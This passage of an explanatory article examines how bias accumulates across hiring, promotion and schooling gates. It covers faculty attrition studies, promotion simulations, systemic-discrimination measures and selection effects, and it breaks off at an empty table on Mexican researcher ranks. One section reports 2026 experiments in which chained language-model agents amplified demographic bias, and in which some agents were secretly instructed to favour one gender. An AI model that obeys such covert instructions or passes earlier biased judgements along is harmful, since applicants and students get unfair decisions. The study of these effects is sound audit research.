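This comparison favours hiring somewhat, because the gradual rise adds 20 points to women's share of new hires, while the attrition scenario closes a gap that is small in any one year. Comparing equal attrition with equal hiring is fairer, because each removes one gap completely. Equal hiring still adds 7.1 points to the first scenario. That average understates the effect of equal hiring in male-dominated areas, because it also lowers women's share where they are a majority, as in health and education.

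The finding is about representation, and "hiring" includes everything that happened before a person's first appointment, from the choice of degree to the decision to apply. The projections therefore don't show that appointment committees are biased. In their published reviews, the peer reviewers of *Gendered hiring and attrition* also noted that the results may not apply outside the United States and that other groups had reached similar conclusions with smaller datasets.

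### Rates of leaving and reasons for leaving

The gap in attrition between women and men is small in any one year, but it grows with seniority. *Gender and retention patterns among U.S. faculty* (Spoon, LaBerge and colleagues, 2023) studied 245,270 professors over a decade. Women were 6% more likely than men to leave in a given year as assistant professors and 19% more likely as full professors, according to CU Boulder's *Harsh workplace climate is pushing women out of academia* (2023). *Forward steps, lingering gaps* reports a figure of 10% for associate professors.

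Such gaps add up over a career, as they did over repeated rounds of the Boston police drug tests. If 5% of male full professors and 5.95% of female full professors left each year, the ratio of women's to men's retention rates would be 0.99 after one year and 0.82 after 20.

The average also hides differences between fields. In slides from a talk before publication, Spoon and colleagues reported no STEM area in which female assistant professors were more likely to leave than male ones. The gaps were larger outside STEM and at less prestigious universities. This helps reconcile their results with older studies that concentrated on the fields where the gap is smallest. Kaminski and Geisler, for example, followed science and engineering faculty at 14 universities and found no systematic gap except in mathematics, according to *Survival Analysis of Faculty Retention and Promotion in the Social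 Sciences*.

Spoon and colleagues also surveyed about 10,000 current and former faculty. Even in fields and at career ages where women and men left at the same rate, women were more likely to feel pushed out of their jobs and men were more likely to feel drawn to better ones. Women cited the workplace climate more often than work-life balance. Spoon told Times Higher Education that it would be a mistake to conclude from equal attrition that universities had reached parity.

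*Devaluation underlies gendered US faculty departures across disciplines and institutions* (Spoon, Mendy and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, supports the finding about climate. It draws on 6,615 written answers about what needed to be different in respondents' jobs. Among current faculty, 38% of women and 16% of men described feeling devalued, meaning excluded, disrespected, mistreated or held to different standards. In a statistical model of departures, this topic accounted for more of the gender gap than the other 11 topics combined.

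Only 14.1% of the people the researchers contacted responded, and the researchers warn against reading the model as proof of causation. People who have left a job may also reinterpret their reasons afterwards. To check this, the researchers used employment records to find respondents who left in the two years after the survey. Of the 42 women who did, 45% had mentioned devaluation in the survey, compared with 14% of the 97 men. These groups are small, but they answered before leaving, so hindsight cannot explain the difference.

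Departures can also contribute to the loss of women when a formal gate has no disparity. *Gender in Science and Engineering Faculties*, which covers 1998 to 2012, found no case in which a woman was denied tenure. But women resigned more often than men, both before and after tenure, which offset part of the gain from stronger recruitment. An audit of the tenure decision alone would have missed this loss, just as stage ratios miss applicants who withdraw.

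### Where the count begins

Research on psychology seems to contradict LaBerge and colleagues. In *Mapping the Gender Attrition Gap in Academic Psychology*, Zhao, Thoma and colleagues (2025) followed 78,216 psychologists who first published between 2000 and 2014, and counted five years without a publication as leaving research. Women were 62% of the entrants, but they left at higher rates than men, and the gap peaked about five years into their careers. The researchers concluded that inequality in psychology has more to do with retention than with recruitment.

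Much of the disagreement comes from where the two groups start counting. If a woman publishes two papers as a doctoral student but never gets a faculty job, Zhao and colleagues count her as a loss through attrition. LaBerge and colleagues never observe her, and her absence lowers women's share of new hires instead. Shaw and Stanton found psychology's largest shortfall between graduate school and the first faculty job, which fits both accounts. The same loss can therefore count as a hiring or retention problem depending on where counting starts, so an audit has to state its starting point.

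Miller and Wai started earlier still, with the bachelor's degree. They found that the step from there to a doctorate no longer loses more women than men in engineering, mathematics, computing and physical science. LaBerge and colleagues did not examine that step, so both findings can be right. In Miller and Wai's estimates for graduates of 1971 to 1975, women were 15% of those with a bachelor's degree and 10% of those who went on to a doctorate. For graduates of 1996 to 2000, the shares were 29% and 28%. Nearly all of the remaining shortage of women was already present at the bachelor's degree, which shifts attention to entry into these fields.

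Most of that shortage also seems to arise before students begin studying these subjects at university. Miller and Wai cite an estimate that women earned 25% of American bachelor's degrees in these subjects, and would have earned only 27% if female students had stayed in them at the same rate as male students.

Miller and Wai used surveys in which people gave the dates and subjects of their own degrees, so they could connect each doctorate to the right group of graduates. Many earlier studies instead compared women's share of bachelor's degrees in one year with their share of doctorates about eight years later, which assumes that everybody takes equally long and stays in the same subject. Miller and Wai's data still miss doctorates that recent graduates will earn later, since 26% of the people who earned these doctorates between 2000 and 2010 had taken more than ten years after the bachelor's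 degree. Miller and Wai therefore also compared groups after the same number of years, and the gap still closed.

The gender gap closed mainly because men became less likely to continue. Among the graduates of 1991–1995, 3.5% of the men earned a doctorate, down from 5.1% two decades earlier, while the women's rate had barely changed, at 3.4%. *Race, Gender, and Faculty Retention in Academic Medicine*, an analysis of four decades of data from 155 American medical schools, found that women who started in the 2010s stayed about as long as men, mostly because men had begun to leave sooner. *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (2024) found that attrition had been rising, and that among scientists in 38 OECD countries who began publishing in 2010, 58.6% of women and 57.6% of men had stopped within nine years. An impact ratio near 1 can mean that a stage has become equally bad for both groups, so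 an audit should report both pass rates beside the ratio.

### The first promotion to manager

Outside universities, the best-known figures come from *Women in the Workplace*, an annual report by the consultancy McKinsey and LeanIn.Org, a non-profit that promotes women's leadership. *Women in the Workplace 2025* (2025) draws on data from 124 organisations with about 3 million employees. It reports that 93 women were promoted to manager for every 100 men. The figure was 82 each for Asian women and Latinas, and 60 for Black women.

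These must be comparisons of promotion rates, since there are far too few Black women in entry-level jobs for companies to promote 60 of them for every 100 men. Read that way, they are stage impact ratios of 0.93, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.60. The ratio for Black women is well below the threshold set by the four-fifths rule, but an audit that compares only women and men would miss this because the ratio for all women is well above it.

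The employee survey in the same report shows a wider gap. Among entry-level staff, 30% of women and 43% of men said they had been promoted in the past two years, a ratio of 0.70. These figures include promotions within the entry level, which the count of new managers leaves out. A person may need one or two of these smaller promotions before becoming a candidate for manager, so the ratio of 0.93 could leave out women who were held back at this earlier, less equal stage.

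The trend is harder to judge. In 2023 the same project reported 87 women promoted for every 100 men across 276 companies, according to Fortune (2023). The rise to 93 may be partly due to a change in which companies took part. According to the 2025 report, its companies employed a higher share of women than typical companies did between 2021 and 2024. The consultancy publishes group averages from companies that volunteered, so outsiders cannot check the results for each company. The report's other headline figure, that women hold 29% of the most senior executive posts, includes women promoted years ago and so reveals little about current promotions.

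### Methods an auditor can borrow

Hiring systems also have stocks, which can mislead in the same way. Suppose 20 women and 20 men pass an assessment every week, and women wait two weeks for an interview while men wait four. The queue then contains 40 women and 80 men. A dashboard would show that women are a third of the candidates awaiting interview, although equal numbers of women and men enter and leave the queue each week. Demographic inertia can also arise if an employer's software searches a database of past applicants, because a change in who applies now will take years to alter the pool.

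The auditor can correct this by following one entry cohort, such as everyone who applied in March, until each person has an outcome. The cohort should start as early as the records allow. If some applications are still open, the auditor can compare cohorts after the same number of weeks, as Miller and Wai compared theirs after the same number of years. Stocks still describe who is in the system, but the stage ratios should be calculated from flows.

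The auditor can then remove one gap at a time, as LaBerge and colleagues did with attrition, and simulate the result many times to see how much of the change could be due to chance. In system A, for example, equalising the résumé screen would raise the number of women with offers from 72 to an average of 80. But in 95% of simulated rounds the number would lie between about 63 and 97, which includes 72. With 10,000 women, the range would be about 747 to 853, and the 720 offers under the existing screen would fall outside it.

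With only 1,000 applicants of each gender, an auditor therefore can't establish from the number of offers that repairing the screen would help. The gap is still detectable at the screen itself, where the difference in pass rates is statistically significant (z ≈ 2.2).

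## How a biased judgement carries forward to later gates

A gate usually produces a record as well as a decision. Screening software assigns a score, an assessor gives a rating, and a manager or a language model may write a summary of the candidate. If the next gate relies on that record, an error in it can reduce a person's chances at both gates. The product rule still gives the correct overall ratio, but a low ratio at the later gate may result from the earlier error rather than from the later gate itself.

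Suppose an employer has 1,000 female and 1,000 male applicants who are equally capable, but its software scores women 0.2 standard deviations too low on average. The employer passes the top-scoring half of all applicants, then uses the same scores to shortlist the top 200.

| | Women | Men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Passed the screen | 460 | 540 | 0.85 |
| Made the shortlist | 83 | 117 | 0.83 |
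| Whole pipeline | 8.3% | 11.7% | 0.71 |

As in system A, each gate satisfies the four-fifths rule but the whole pipeline does not. The shortlisting gate adds no bias of its own. Its ratio is 0.83 because it applies a higher cut-off to the same faulty score. If the employer instead used a fair test unrelated to the score to choose 200 of the remaining 1,000 people, about 92 women and 108 men would get through, and the overall ratio would stay at 0.85.

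### Simulated promotions

Much of the research on how small biases accumulate uses simulated companies. The model that later work builds on is *Male-Female Differences: A Computer Simulation* (1996), by Martell, Lane and Emrich. It works as follows:

1. The company has eight levels, with 500 people at the bottom, then 350, 200, 150, 100, 75 and 40, and 10 at the top. Women and men start in equal numbers.
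2. Everyone has a performance rating. Ratings follow a bell curve, and bias makes men's slightly higher on average.
3. In each round, some people at every level leave at random.
4. The company fills the vacancies with the highest-rated people from the level below, and hires new people at the bottom.

Women ended up with 29% of the top posts when gender explained 5% of the variation in ratings, and 35% when it explained only 1%.

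A bias of 1% sounds negligible partly because of the units. If gender explains a share r² of the variation, the gap between women's and men's averages is 2r/√(1 − r²) standard deviations. An r² of 1% therefore means a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, the same as in the hiring example above, and 5% means a gap of 0.46. If a company promotes the top 15% of a level with equal numbers of women and men, the smaller gap gives women a 12.7% chance of promotion and men a 17.4% chance, a ratio of 0.73. The larger gap gives a ratio of 0.49. A single promotion round can therefore fail the four-fifths rule at either level of bias.

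Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007), in *Simulating Gender Stratification*, tested the same idea in simulated companies of 757, 3,578 and 27,531 managers. Women's share fell faster when more people could compete for each vacancy. Smaller companies kept more women in senior posts because they had fewer levels, and so fewer competitions, between the bottom and the top. But even a 5% bias did not reduce women's share of the upper levels to the 17% the researchers were trying to reproduce.

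The bias had a much larger effect when combined with other obstacles. One of these was a division between "line" jobs, which run the core business, and "staff" jobs, which support it. This division alone reduced women's share of chief executives to between 25% and 30%. Together with a 5% bias in ratings, it reduced the share to 5% in the large company and 10% in the small one. An auditor who tested each obstacle separately would have underestimated their combined effect.

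*Insidious Nonetheless* (Du, Nordell and Joseph, 2021) explicitly models how judgements carry forward. Employees work on projects that succeed or fail at random, at the same rate for women and men. Each success adds to an employee's running total of "perceived promotability", and each failure subtracts from it. This total carries over from one promotion round to the next. Before each round, 15% of the staff leave at random, and the company then promotes the people with the highest totals.

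Du and colleagues added six biases that earlier research had documented, such as giving women less credit for success and fewer important projects. They set the credit bias so that gender explained 2.2% of the variation in credit. A success that earned a man 10 points earned a woman about 9.7, and a failure that lost him 10 points lost her about 10.3. Women held half the posts at every level when there was no bias, but with all six biases, men held 84% of the top posts in the published version of the model.

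The biases that operated most often did the most damage. Passing women over for important projects had a large effect on the few people involved, but it happened too rarely to change every level of the company, while the small deductions applied to nearly every project. Du and colleagues also gave the company a temporary quota for women. The gap returned after the quota ended, because the quota had changed who got promoted without permanently changing how people earned credit. The exception was when they assumed that attitudes in wider society had no influence on how the company evaluated projects.

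### How far the simulations hold

Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the 1996 simulation and found that it depends on three conditions. The male advantage takes decades of typical promotion cycles to build up. The gap between women's and men's average ratings must stay constant, and ratings must vary by the same amount within each group. People must leave at random, at a low and constant rate.

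The need for decades seems to conflict with some popular accounts. Emory University's *This Is How Everyday Sexism Could Stop You From Getting That Promotion* (2021) describes a similar simulation of 10 years of promotion cycles at an invented company called NormCorp. The difference may come from how a cycle is defined. Du and colleagues reported results after 20 cycles. Completing those in 10 years would require two promotion rounds a year, and with 15% of the staff leaving before each round, about 28% would leave annually. The number of rounds matters more than the number of years, and a hiring pipeline can put an application through several gates in a week.

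Meldgin and colleagues then varied the conditions. Bias accumulated more when fewer people left. A likely reason is that fewer departures create fewer vacancies, so each promotion is more selective. With a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, the impact ratio falls from 0.73 when the company promotes the top 15% to 0.66 when it promotes the top 5%. Bias accumulated less when departures depended more strongly on performance.

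They also found that a difference in how widely ratings vary can matter more than a difference in their averages. Suppose women and men have the same average rating, but the standard deviation of men's ratings is 20% larger. If the cut-off is two standard deviations above the average of women's ratings, 2.3% of women and 4.8% of men qualify, a ratio of 0.48. If the ratings varied equally and men's average were 0.2 standard deviations higher, the ratio at the same cut-off would be 0.63. An auditor who compares only average scores could miss a large disparity at a selective gate.

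Meldgin and colleagues suggest that developing talent and recognising high performers may help women more than programmes to reduce bias in evaluations. The simulations can't show whether this is true, because it depends on how large the differences in real ratings are. *Gender differences in performance and development potential and resulting impacts on promotions* (Kordsmeyer et al., 2026) analysed the ratings of 20,199 employees at one multinational company and found that men received higher ratings, but the differences were small to negligible. A gap in ratings may also partly reflect differences in performance rather than bias.

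There is evidence that old ratings influence new ones. Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser studied a multinational company where managers normally saw employees' self-ratings before giving their own. When an outside disruption made the self-ratings unavailable, managers' ratings became less closely tied to them. The gender and race gaps stayed the same, even though women of colour had rated themselves lowest, because managers relied on previous years' ratings instead. Women of colour with no history at the company seemed to benefit, although the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

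This result suggests that removing one source of bias from a gate may achieve little if the people or software there can still see an older record that reflects the same bias. Not all the gaps in this company ran in the expected direction, since managers generally rated White women above men.

### Treating unequal records equally

A later gate can follow its rules and still pass on a disparity. Economists usually define discrimination as the direct effect of a person's group on a decision. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) adds a measure of the indirect effect, which arises when discrimination in other decisions has already changed the information about a person. Bohren and colleagues use criminal records as an example in a 2022 draft. If the police discriminate by race, equally qualified applicants will have different records, and an employer who applies the same rule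 to every record will still hire the groups at different rates.

A hypothetical example shows how to separate the two effects. An assessor interviews 100 women and 100 men who are equally qualified, and rates 60 of the men and 40 of the women as "strong". Screening software that has no information about gender then passes half of those rated strong and a fifth of the others. It passes 38 men (30 + 8) and 32 women (20 + 12), so the women's pass rate is 0.84 times the men's. The software does not discriminate directly, so the whole gap of 6 percentage points is systemic.

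Now suppose the software does have information about gender, and passes only 45% of the women with a strong assessment. The number of women who pass falls to 30, and the gap grows to 8 points. If P(s) is the share of a group with record s, and A(s) is the share of people with that record who pass, the gap is

Σ P_w(s) × [A_m(s) − A_w(s)] + Σ A_m(s) × [P_m(s) − P_w(s)]

where m stands for men and w for women. The left-hand sum is the direct part, because it compares women and men with the same record. Here it is 0.40 × (0.50 − 0.45), or 2 points. The right-hand sum is the systemic part, because it compares the records that equally qualified women and men have. It comes to 6 points. As with the earlier split of percentage points between gates, the result depends on the choice of weights. Using men's records for the direct part and women's pass rates for the systemic part would give 3 and 5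 points.

A common test for discrimination is to change the name on an application and check whether the decision changes. An auditor who ran this test only on the software would find any direct discrimination but miss the systemic discrimination carried forward from the earlier assessment, because that assessment would stay the same. To find both, the auditor would have to change the name before the assessor saw the application, then send the resulting assessment to the software.

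Bohren and colleagues used this principle to develop the *iterated audit*, an experimental design that follows the consequences of one decision into the next. In one of their two field experiments, racial discrimination accumulated over several rounds of hiring, partly because employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers. Someone who is denied an early job because of discrimination has less experience when they apply for the next one, and so faces more discrimination.

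In a revised draft, Bohren and colleagues distinguish two causes of systemic discrimination that need different remedies. One is that equally skilled people receive different signals of their skill, as with the biased assessments above. The other is that discrimination has denied people opportunities to develop the skill. An employer can correct for biased assessments by replacing the assessor or ignoring the assessments. Neither step corrects for lost experience, because the person's record is accurate.

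The result depends on who counts as qualified, as with the résumés that Bower and colleagues describe. If the auditor relies on the assessor's description, the systemic part of the disparity disappears by definition, so the auditor needs a measure of qualification that did not come from the earlier gate.

### Chains of language-model agents

Software can also contain several language-model agents that read each other's output, so an agent that summarises applications can influence another that scores them. Two experiments from 2026 examined what happens to bias in such systems.

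In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) connected four agents, all copies of the same language model, in a chain. They used 70 scenarios, including visa applications, job offers and organ transplants, each with three candidates who differed in age, gender and race. Each agent gave the three candidates probabilities that summed to 1 and explained its choice. The next agent received the original question and all the earlier explanations.

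Li and colleagues measured bias with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if all three candidates get the same probability and rises as the probabilities become more unequal. In their worked examples, it equals two-thirds of the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities, so a split of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has a Gini of 0.27, and one of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a Gini of 0.40. The table gives the average Gini across the scenarios.

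| Model | First agent | Fourth agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.133 | 0.186 | +39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.270 | 0.384 | +42% |
| Step-1 | 0.070 | 0.085 | +22% |
| GPT-4o | 0.077 | 0.109 | +41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.099 | 0.163 | +65% |
| GLM-4v | 0.151 | 0.194 | +29% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.140 | 0.212 | +52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.149 | 0.119 | −20% |

Chains amplified bias in seven of the eight models, but the preferences of Gemini 1.5 Pro became more even, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that chains consistently amplify bias does not hold for all eight. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the changes may differ in size in current ones.

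Giving the agents different professions, such as doctor or lawyer, did not prevent the increase for most models. An agent assigned to critically review the earlier answers was more useful. Its Gini was lower than the previous agent's for six of the eight models, though in some cases only slightly. With DeepSeek-V3, it fell from 0.147 to 0.091. But the Gini rose for all eight models with the next agent, which summarised the discussion.

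More elaborate arrangements of agents often increased bias. When Li and colleagues connected four groups of agents in sequence, GPT-4o's Gini coefficient rose from 0.067 to 0.160. Mixing two models in one system gave a result between those of the two models alone.

They attribute the growth to agents treating earlier explanations as good evidence, even when those explanations rested only on a small random preference. A comparison within chains of DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-R1 supports this, because the Gini rose more when each agent saw all the previous opinions than when it saw only the latest one. The test would have been stronger if it had included agents that answered the same question repeatedly without seeing any earlier opinions, to measure how much repetition alone contributes.

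A single sentence of background information could also introduce a bias that later agents carry forward. In a visa scenario, a Gemini model assigned probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to three applicants aged 40, 60 and 90. Li and colleagues then added a statement that young people are often responsible for innovative achievements. The first agent gave the 40-year-old 0.6, and the next three agents all gave 0.7. This is one example, but a hiring system that retrieves documents for its agents could have the same weakness.

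However, the experiment is poor evidence of how much unfair bias such systems have. The prompts told the agents to consider age, race and gender, which an employer's system should ignore. Unequal probabilities were also sometimes reasonable. In one transplant scenario, the agents preferred a 50-year-old to patients aged 80 and 90 because of life expectancy. In a job scenario, only one candidate's description mentioned a diversity initiative, and the agents cited it as a reason for preferring that candidate.

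The Gini coefficient does not correspond to an impact ratio, because it ignores which group benefits. If a chain strongly favoured women in half the scenarios and men equally strongly in the other half, the average Gini would be high but the impact ratio could be 1. To calculate the ratio, an auditor would have to count how often each agent's first choice came from each group. Li and colleagues did this for the last agent in a DeepSeek-V3 chain and found a preference for younger people, women and Black people. They would have needed the same count for the first agent to show that this disparity between groups had grown along the chain.

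### When later agents reduce the bias

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put a known bias into particular agents and measured its effect on the final result. The agents predicted which secondary-school students would fail a course, using records of 395 mathematics students and 649 students of Portuguese. The researchers secretly told some agents to favour female students in borderline cases, then repeated the experiment but told them to favour male students instead.

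The study compared three systems. The simplest had only a prediction agent. The second added an agent that summarised patterns in the data for the prediction agent. The largest also had a conventional machine-learning model, which never received the biased instruction, and a judge agent. If the prediction agent and the machine-learning model agreed on whether a student would fail, the system used the machine-learning model's probability; otherwise, the judge decided.

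Their measure, *Favor Bias Strength*, compares the predictions with those of the same system without the instruction:

FBS = (b_f − r_f) + (r_o − b_o)

Here b is a group's predicted failure rate without the instruction, and r is the rate with the instruction. The subscripts f and o mark the favoured group and the other group. If the instruction lowers women's predicted failure rate by 15 percentage points and raises men's by 5, the FBS is 0.20. The table gives the results for the mathematics students when the instruction favoured women.

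| Model | One agent, biased | Two agents, only the summary agent biased | Two agents, both biased | Three agents, separate effects added up | Three agents, all biased at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.066 | 0.132 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | −0.031 | 0.111 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.228 | 0.497 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.006 | 0.161 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
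| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.296 | 0.145 | 0.226 | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Average | 0.246 | 0.083 | 0.225 | 0.153 | 0.157 |

The clearest test of carry-forward is the system in which only the summary agent was biased. The prediction agent had no instruction to favour anyone, so any effect had to come through the summary. The effect was large for Gemini 3, noticeable for Qwen3.6-Plus and close to zero for DeepSeek-V3.2. With the Portuguese students, an instruction favouring women had almost no effect, while one favouring men had an effect of 0.103 for Gemini 3 and 0.086 for Qwen3.6-Plus. A biased summary can therefore influence a neutral agent, but how much depends on the model and the data.

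Wu and colleagues conclude that agents together can amplify bias by more than the sum of their separate effects. The best example is Gemini 3 in the largest system, where the separate effects added up to 0.188 but the joint effect was 0.366. GPT-5.4 also exceeded its sum, but chance could explain the difference. For the other three models, the joint effect was smaller than the sum. The test set contained only about 79 mathematics students, so many of the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

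Across whole systems, the average FBS fell as the number of biased agents rose, from 0.246 with one to 0.225 with two and 0.157 with three. Adding a second agent increased the bias for Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 but reduced it for the other three models. The three-agent figure is probably lower largely because of the machine-learning model, whose predictions the instruction could not change.

The machine-learning model helped most when the other agents were unbiased. If only the prediction agent was biased, the FBS averaged 0.205 in the two-agent system and 0.054 in the largest one, a reduction of 74%. When every agent was biased, the prediction agent disagreed with the machine-learning model more often, and more cases went to a judge that was also biased. An independent check therefore also needs a way to resolve disagreements that does not rely on the biased agents.

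FBS is closer to an impact ratio than the Gini coefficient is, because it shows which group benefits. But like any measure of percentage-point changes, it can have the same value for very different impact ratios. If an instruction lowers women's predicted failure rate by 10 points and raises men's by 10, the FBS is 0.20 whatever the starting rates. The ratio of men's pass rate to women's is then 0.78 if both groups started with a failure rate of 20%, but 0.50 if they started at 70%.

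FBS also leaves out any disparity that existed before the instruction. A system that already passed women at half the men's rate would have an FBS of zero if the instruction had no effect. The machine-learning model could have such a disparity too, since it learned from past results. An auditor would need each group's predicted pass rate after each agent. Neither experiment removed anyone between agents, so the auditor would also have to choose a cut-off at each step before calculating stage impact ratios.

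## How early selection hides bias at later gates

A gate also changes who reaches the next one. If a résumé screen is harder for women to pass than for equally qualified men, the women who pass will be better qualified on average than the men who pass, and they should pass a fair assessment more often. System B in the first section may have worked this way, since women passed its screen at 0.70 times the men's rate and its assessment at 1.20 times. An auditor who expects women and men to pass every fair gate at equal rates will misjudge gates that follow a biased one, and may approve a later gate that is also biased.

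### Stronger survivors

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 candidates, 400 strong and 600 ordinary. The first gate passes all of A's strong candidates and half of its ordinary ones, but only 90% of B's strong candidates and a sixth of its ordinary ones. The table compares two versions of the second gate. The fair version passes 50% of strong candidates and 10% of ordinary ones in both groups. The biased version passes A's candidates at the same rates, but only 40% of B's strong candidates and 8% of its ordinary ones.

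| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered | 1,000 (400 strong) | 1,000 (400 strong) | – |
| Passed gate 1 | 700 (400 strong) | 460 (360 strong) | 0.66 |
| Passed gate 2, fair version | 230 | 190 | 1.26 |
| Passed gate 2, biased version | 230 | 152 | 1.01 |
| Whole pipeline, fair gate 2 | 23% | 19% | 0.83 |
| Whole pipeline, biased gate 2 | 23% | 15.2% | 0.66 |

After the first gate, 78% of B's remaining candidates are strong, compared with 57% of A's. The fair second gate therefore passes B's candidates at 1.26 times the rate of A's and seems to favour B. The biased version passes B's candidates at 0.8 times the rate of equally good candidates from A, but B's overall pass rate is still 1.26 × 0.8, or 1.01, times A's, so an auditor would probably approve it.

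The end-to-end ratio reflects the harm, falling from 0.83 to 0.66, but it doesn't show the cause. The stage ratios of 0.66 and 1.01 suggest that the first gate causes the whole disparity. But if the employer repaired that gate so that it treated both groups the way it treats group A, the ratio at the second gate would drop from 1.01 to 0.80, even though the second gate hadn't changed.

When the first gate has a ratio of 0.66, a fair second gate can have a ratio above, equal to or below 1, depending on how the first gate rejects people. In the example, the first gate sets a higher bar for B, which removes mostly ordinary candidates and pushes the second gate's ratio above 1. The first gate could instead reject B's candidates partly at random, passing both strong and ordinary candidates at 0.66 times the rates for A. Both groups of survivors would then have the same mix of strong and ordinary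 candidates, and a fair second gate would have a ratio of 1. Or the first gate might be unable to judge B's candidates and pass 46% of them regardless of ability. Only 40% of B's survivors would then be strong, and a fair second gate would have a ratio of 0.79.

### School transitions

Sociologists of education have argued about this problem for decades. In an influential 1980 study, Robert Mare treated schooling as six transitions, from finishing elementary school to starting postgraduate study. Using a 1973 survey of American men, he counted at each transition only the people who had completed the one before. He found that the effects of some measures of family background became smaller from one transition to the next. Hauser and Andrew (2005), who returned to his data in *Another Look at the Stratification of Educational Transitions*, explain that earlier researchers had mostly modelled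 the total amount of schooling and had emphasised how stable the influence of family background was.

In *Life Cycle Schooling and Dynamic Selection Bias*, Cameron and Heckman (1998) objected to the conclusion that education becomes fairer at higher levels. They argued that it depends on arbitrary assumptions about statistical distributions and implies that students decide on each step without considering the later ones. Their alternative model explained the same data with fewer parameters.

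Holm and Jæger (2008), in *Selection Bias in Educational Transition Models*, explain how selection can make a constant effect appear to shrink. A student from a poor family who finishes high school probably has unusual ability or motivation, while a student from a rich family may finish without either. Among those who finish, the poorer students' greater ability or motivation makes up for part of their disadvantage. If a survey doesn't measure these traits, family background will seem to matter less for entering college than it does.

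In their model, the quantity that researchers actually estimate at the second transition is approximately

(βx + ρλ) ÷ σ

where βx is the true contribution of family background x. The term ρ is the correlation between the unmeasured qualities that help at the first transition and those that help at the second. The term λ is largest for students whose background made them least likely to get through the first, so ρλ offsets some of their disadvantage. Dividing by σ works in the other direction. It is less than 1, because survivors resemble each other more than the original group did, and this inflates the estimated effect. In practice, researchers usually can't separate the two distortions.

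Holm and Jæger used data from the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and the Netherlands. Standard models showed the usual decline in the effect of background. Without assumptions about distributions, the data were equally consistent with a declining effect and a constant one. Within single countries, the samples were too small to estimate ρ well. When Holm and Jæger pooled three of the countries and used national differences in transition rates to estimate the selection, the effect became largely constant. This is reasonable evidence that selection produced much of the decline, but it relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

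The choice of who to count also affects differences between ethnic groups. Cameron and Heckman (2001), in *The Dynamics of Educational Attainment for Black, Hispanic, and White Males*, followed young American men from about age 15. Among those who completed high school, 61% of White men, 53% of Hispanic men and 50% of Black men entered college by age 24. These gaps of 8 and 11 percentage points compare with gaps of 12 to 14 points among all the young men. Minority students who complete high school are a select group, so even the smaller gaps don't show how colleges or circumstances affect people of equal ability.

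### Discrimination that reverses

Later evaluators may also favour a group because they believe its survivors are stronger, whether or not this is true. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019), in *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, tested this on an online mathematics forum where users' votes on each other's posts add up to a public reputation score. They posted 280 original questions under male and female names, half from new accounts and half from accounts they had built up to the top quarter of the forum by reputation. Before posting from the high-reputation accounts, they reassigned the names at random, so the accounts with female names had not needed better work to earn their scores.

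| Account | Women's questions with an upvote | Men's questions with an upvote | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 56% | 73% | 0.77 |
| High reputation | 65% | 42% | 1.55 |

Voters favoured men among new accounts but women among accounts with high reputations. Random assignment rules out the explanation that the women who reached high reputations were stronger, so the reversal must come from how voters interpreted the names and scores. The researchers suggest that some voters knew women faced a higher standard, and concluded that a woman with a given reputation was probably better than a man with the same one.

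Their theory separates three possible sources of discrimination. For a newcomer, the gap between the evaluations of a man and a woman who seem equally good is

w(m − f) + c

where m and f are what the evaluator believes about the average ability of men and women, w is the weight given to those beliefs, and c is any dislike of rewarding women. If dislike were the only cause, the gap would continue at every level of reputation. If all evaluators shared the same accurate beliefs and knew this, good reputations would shrink the gap but never reverse it. A reversal therefore suggests that at least some evaluators hold mistaken beliefs.

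Votes on answers support this explanation. Voters can check whether an answer is correct, while the quality of a question is a matter of taste, so beliefs about gender should affect votes on answers less. The researchers posted answers from another 140 new accounts and found no significant difference between women and men. If voters had simply disliked rewarding women, the gap should have appeared for answers too.

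The reversal does not make up for the earlier discrimination. In the model, women still receive lower evaluations than men whose work has been equally good throughout, and some women never reach the stage where evaluators favour them. In the forum's records, among accounts whose usernames revealed a gender, women held 21% of those with fewer than 100 reputation points and 13% of those with 100 to 240. These figures count the accounts at each level and do not track users as they move between levels, so discrimination may not be the only reason for the decline.

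Bohren and colleagues also cite similar reversals in other markets. Several studies of employers found that women were less likely than men to get jobs with promotion prospects, but more likely to be promoted once they had one. Female artists are less likely to reach the resale market, but the work of those who reach it sells at a 4.4% premium. Nobody reassigned names at random in these markets, so either stronger survivors or evaluators' beliefs could explain the results. Under either explanation, women's success at a late stage is not good evidence that the early stages were fair.

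Early discrimination may also have lasting effects that no later preference corrects. In a theoretical model, Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2023) find that early discrimination has large consequences for a career if employers mainly observe workers' failures on the job, but only minor ones if they mainly observe successes.

### Promotion among researchers in Mexico

If a group's survivors are stronger than other groups' survivors, a ratio of 1 at the next gate is already suspicious, and a low ratio is more serious than it looks. This seems to be the case in Mexico's national system for ranking researchers, which gives members a monthly payment and one of four ranks (Candidate, Level 1, Level 2 or Level 3). *Unpacking gender discrepancies in academic promotion across STEM fields in Mexico* (Lanahan, Gonzalez-Brambila and Armanios, 2025) traced 18,799 members between 1991 and 2011, 28% of them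 women.

They report that 13% of women and 22% of men reached Level 2. These are shares of all members, including those who never reached Level 1, so they combine two gates. The highest rank that each member reached gives approximate rates for the separate steps:

| Step | Women | Men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
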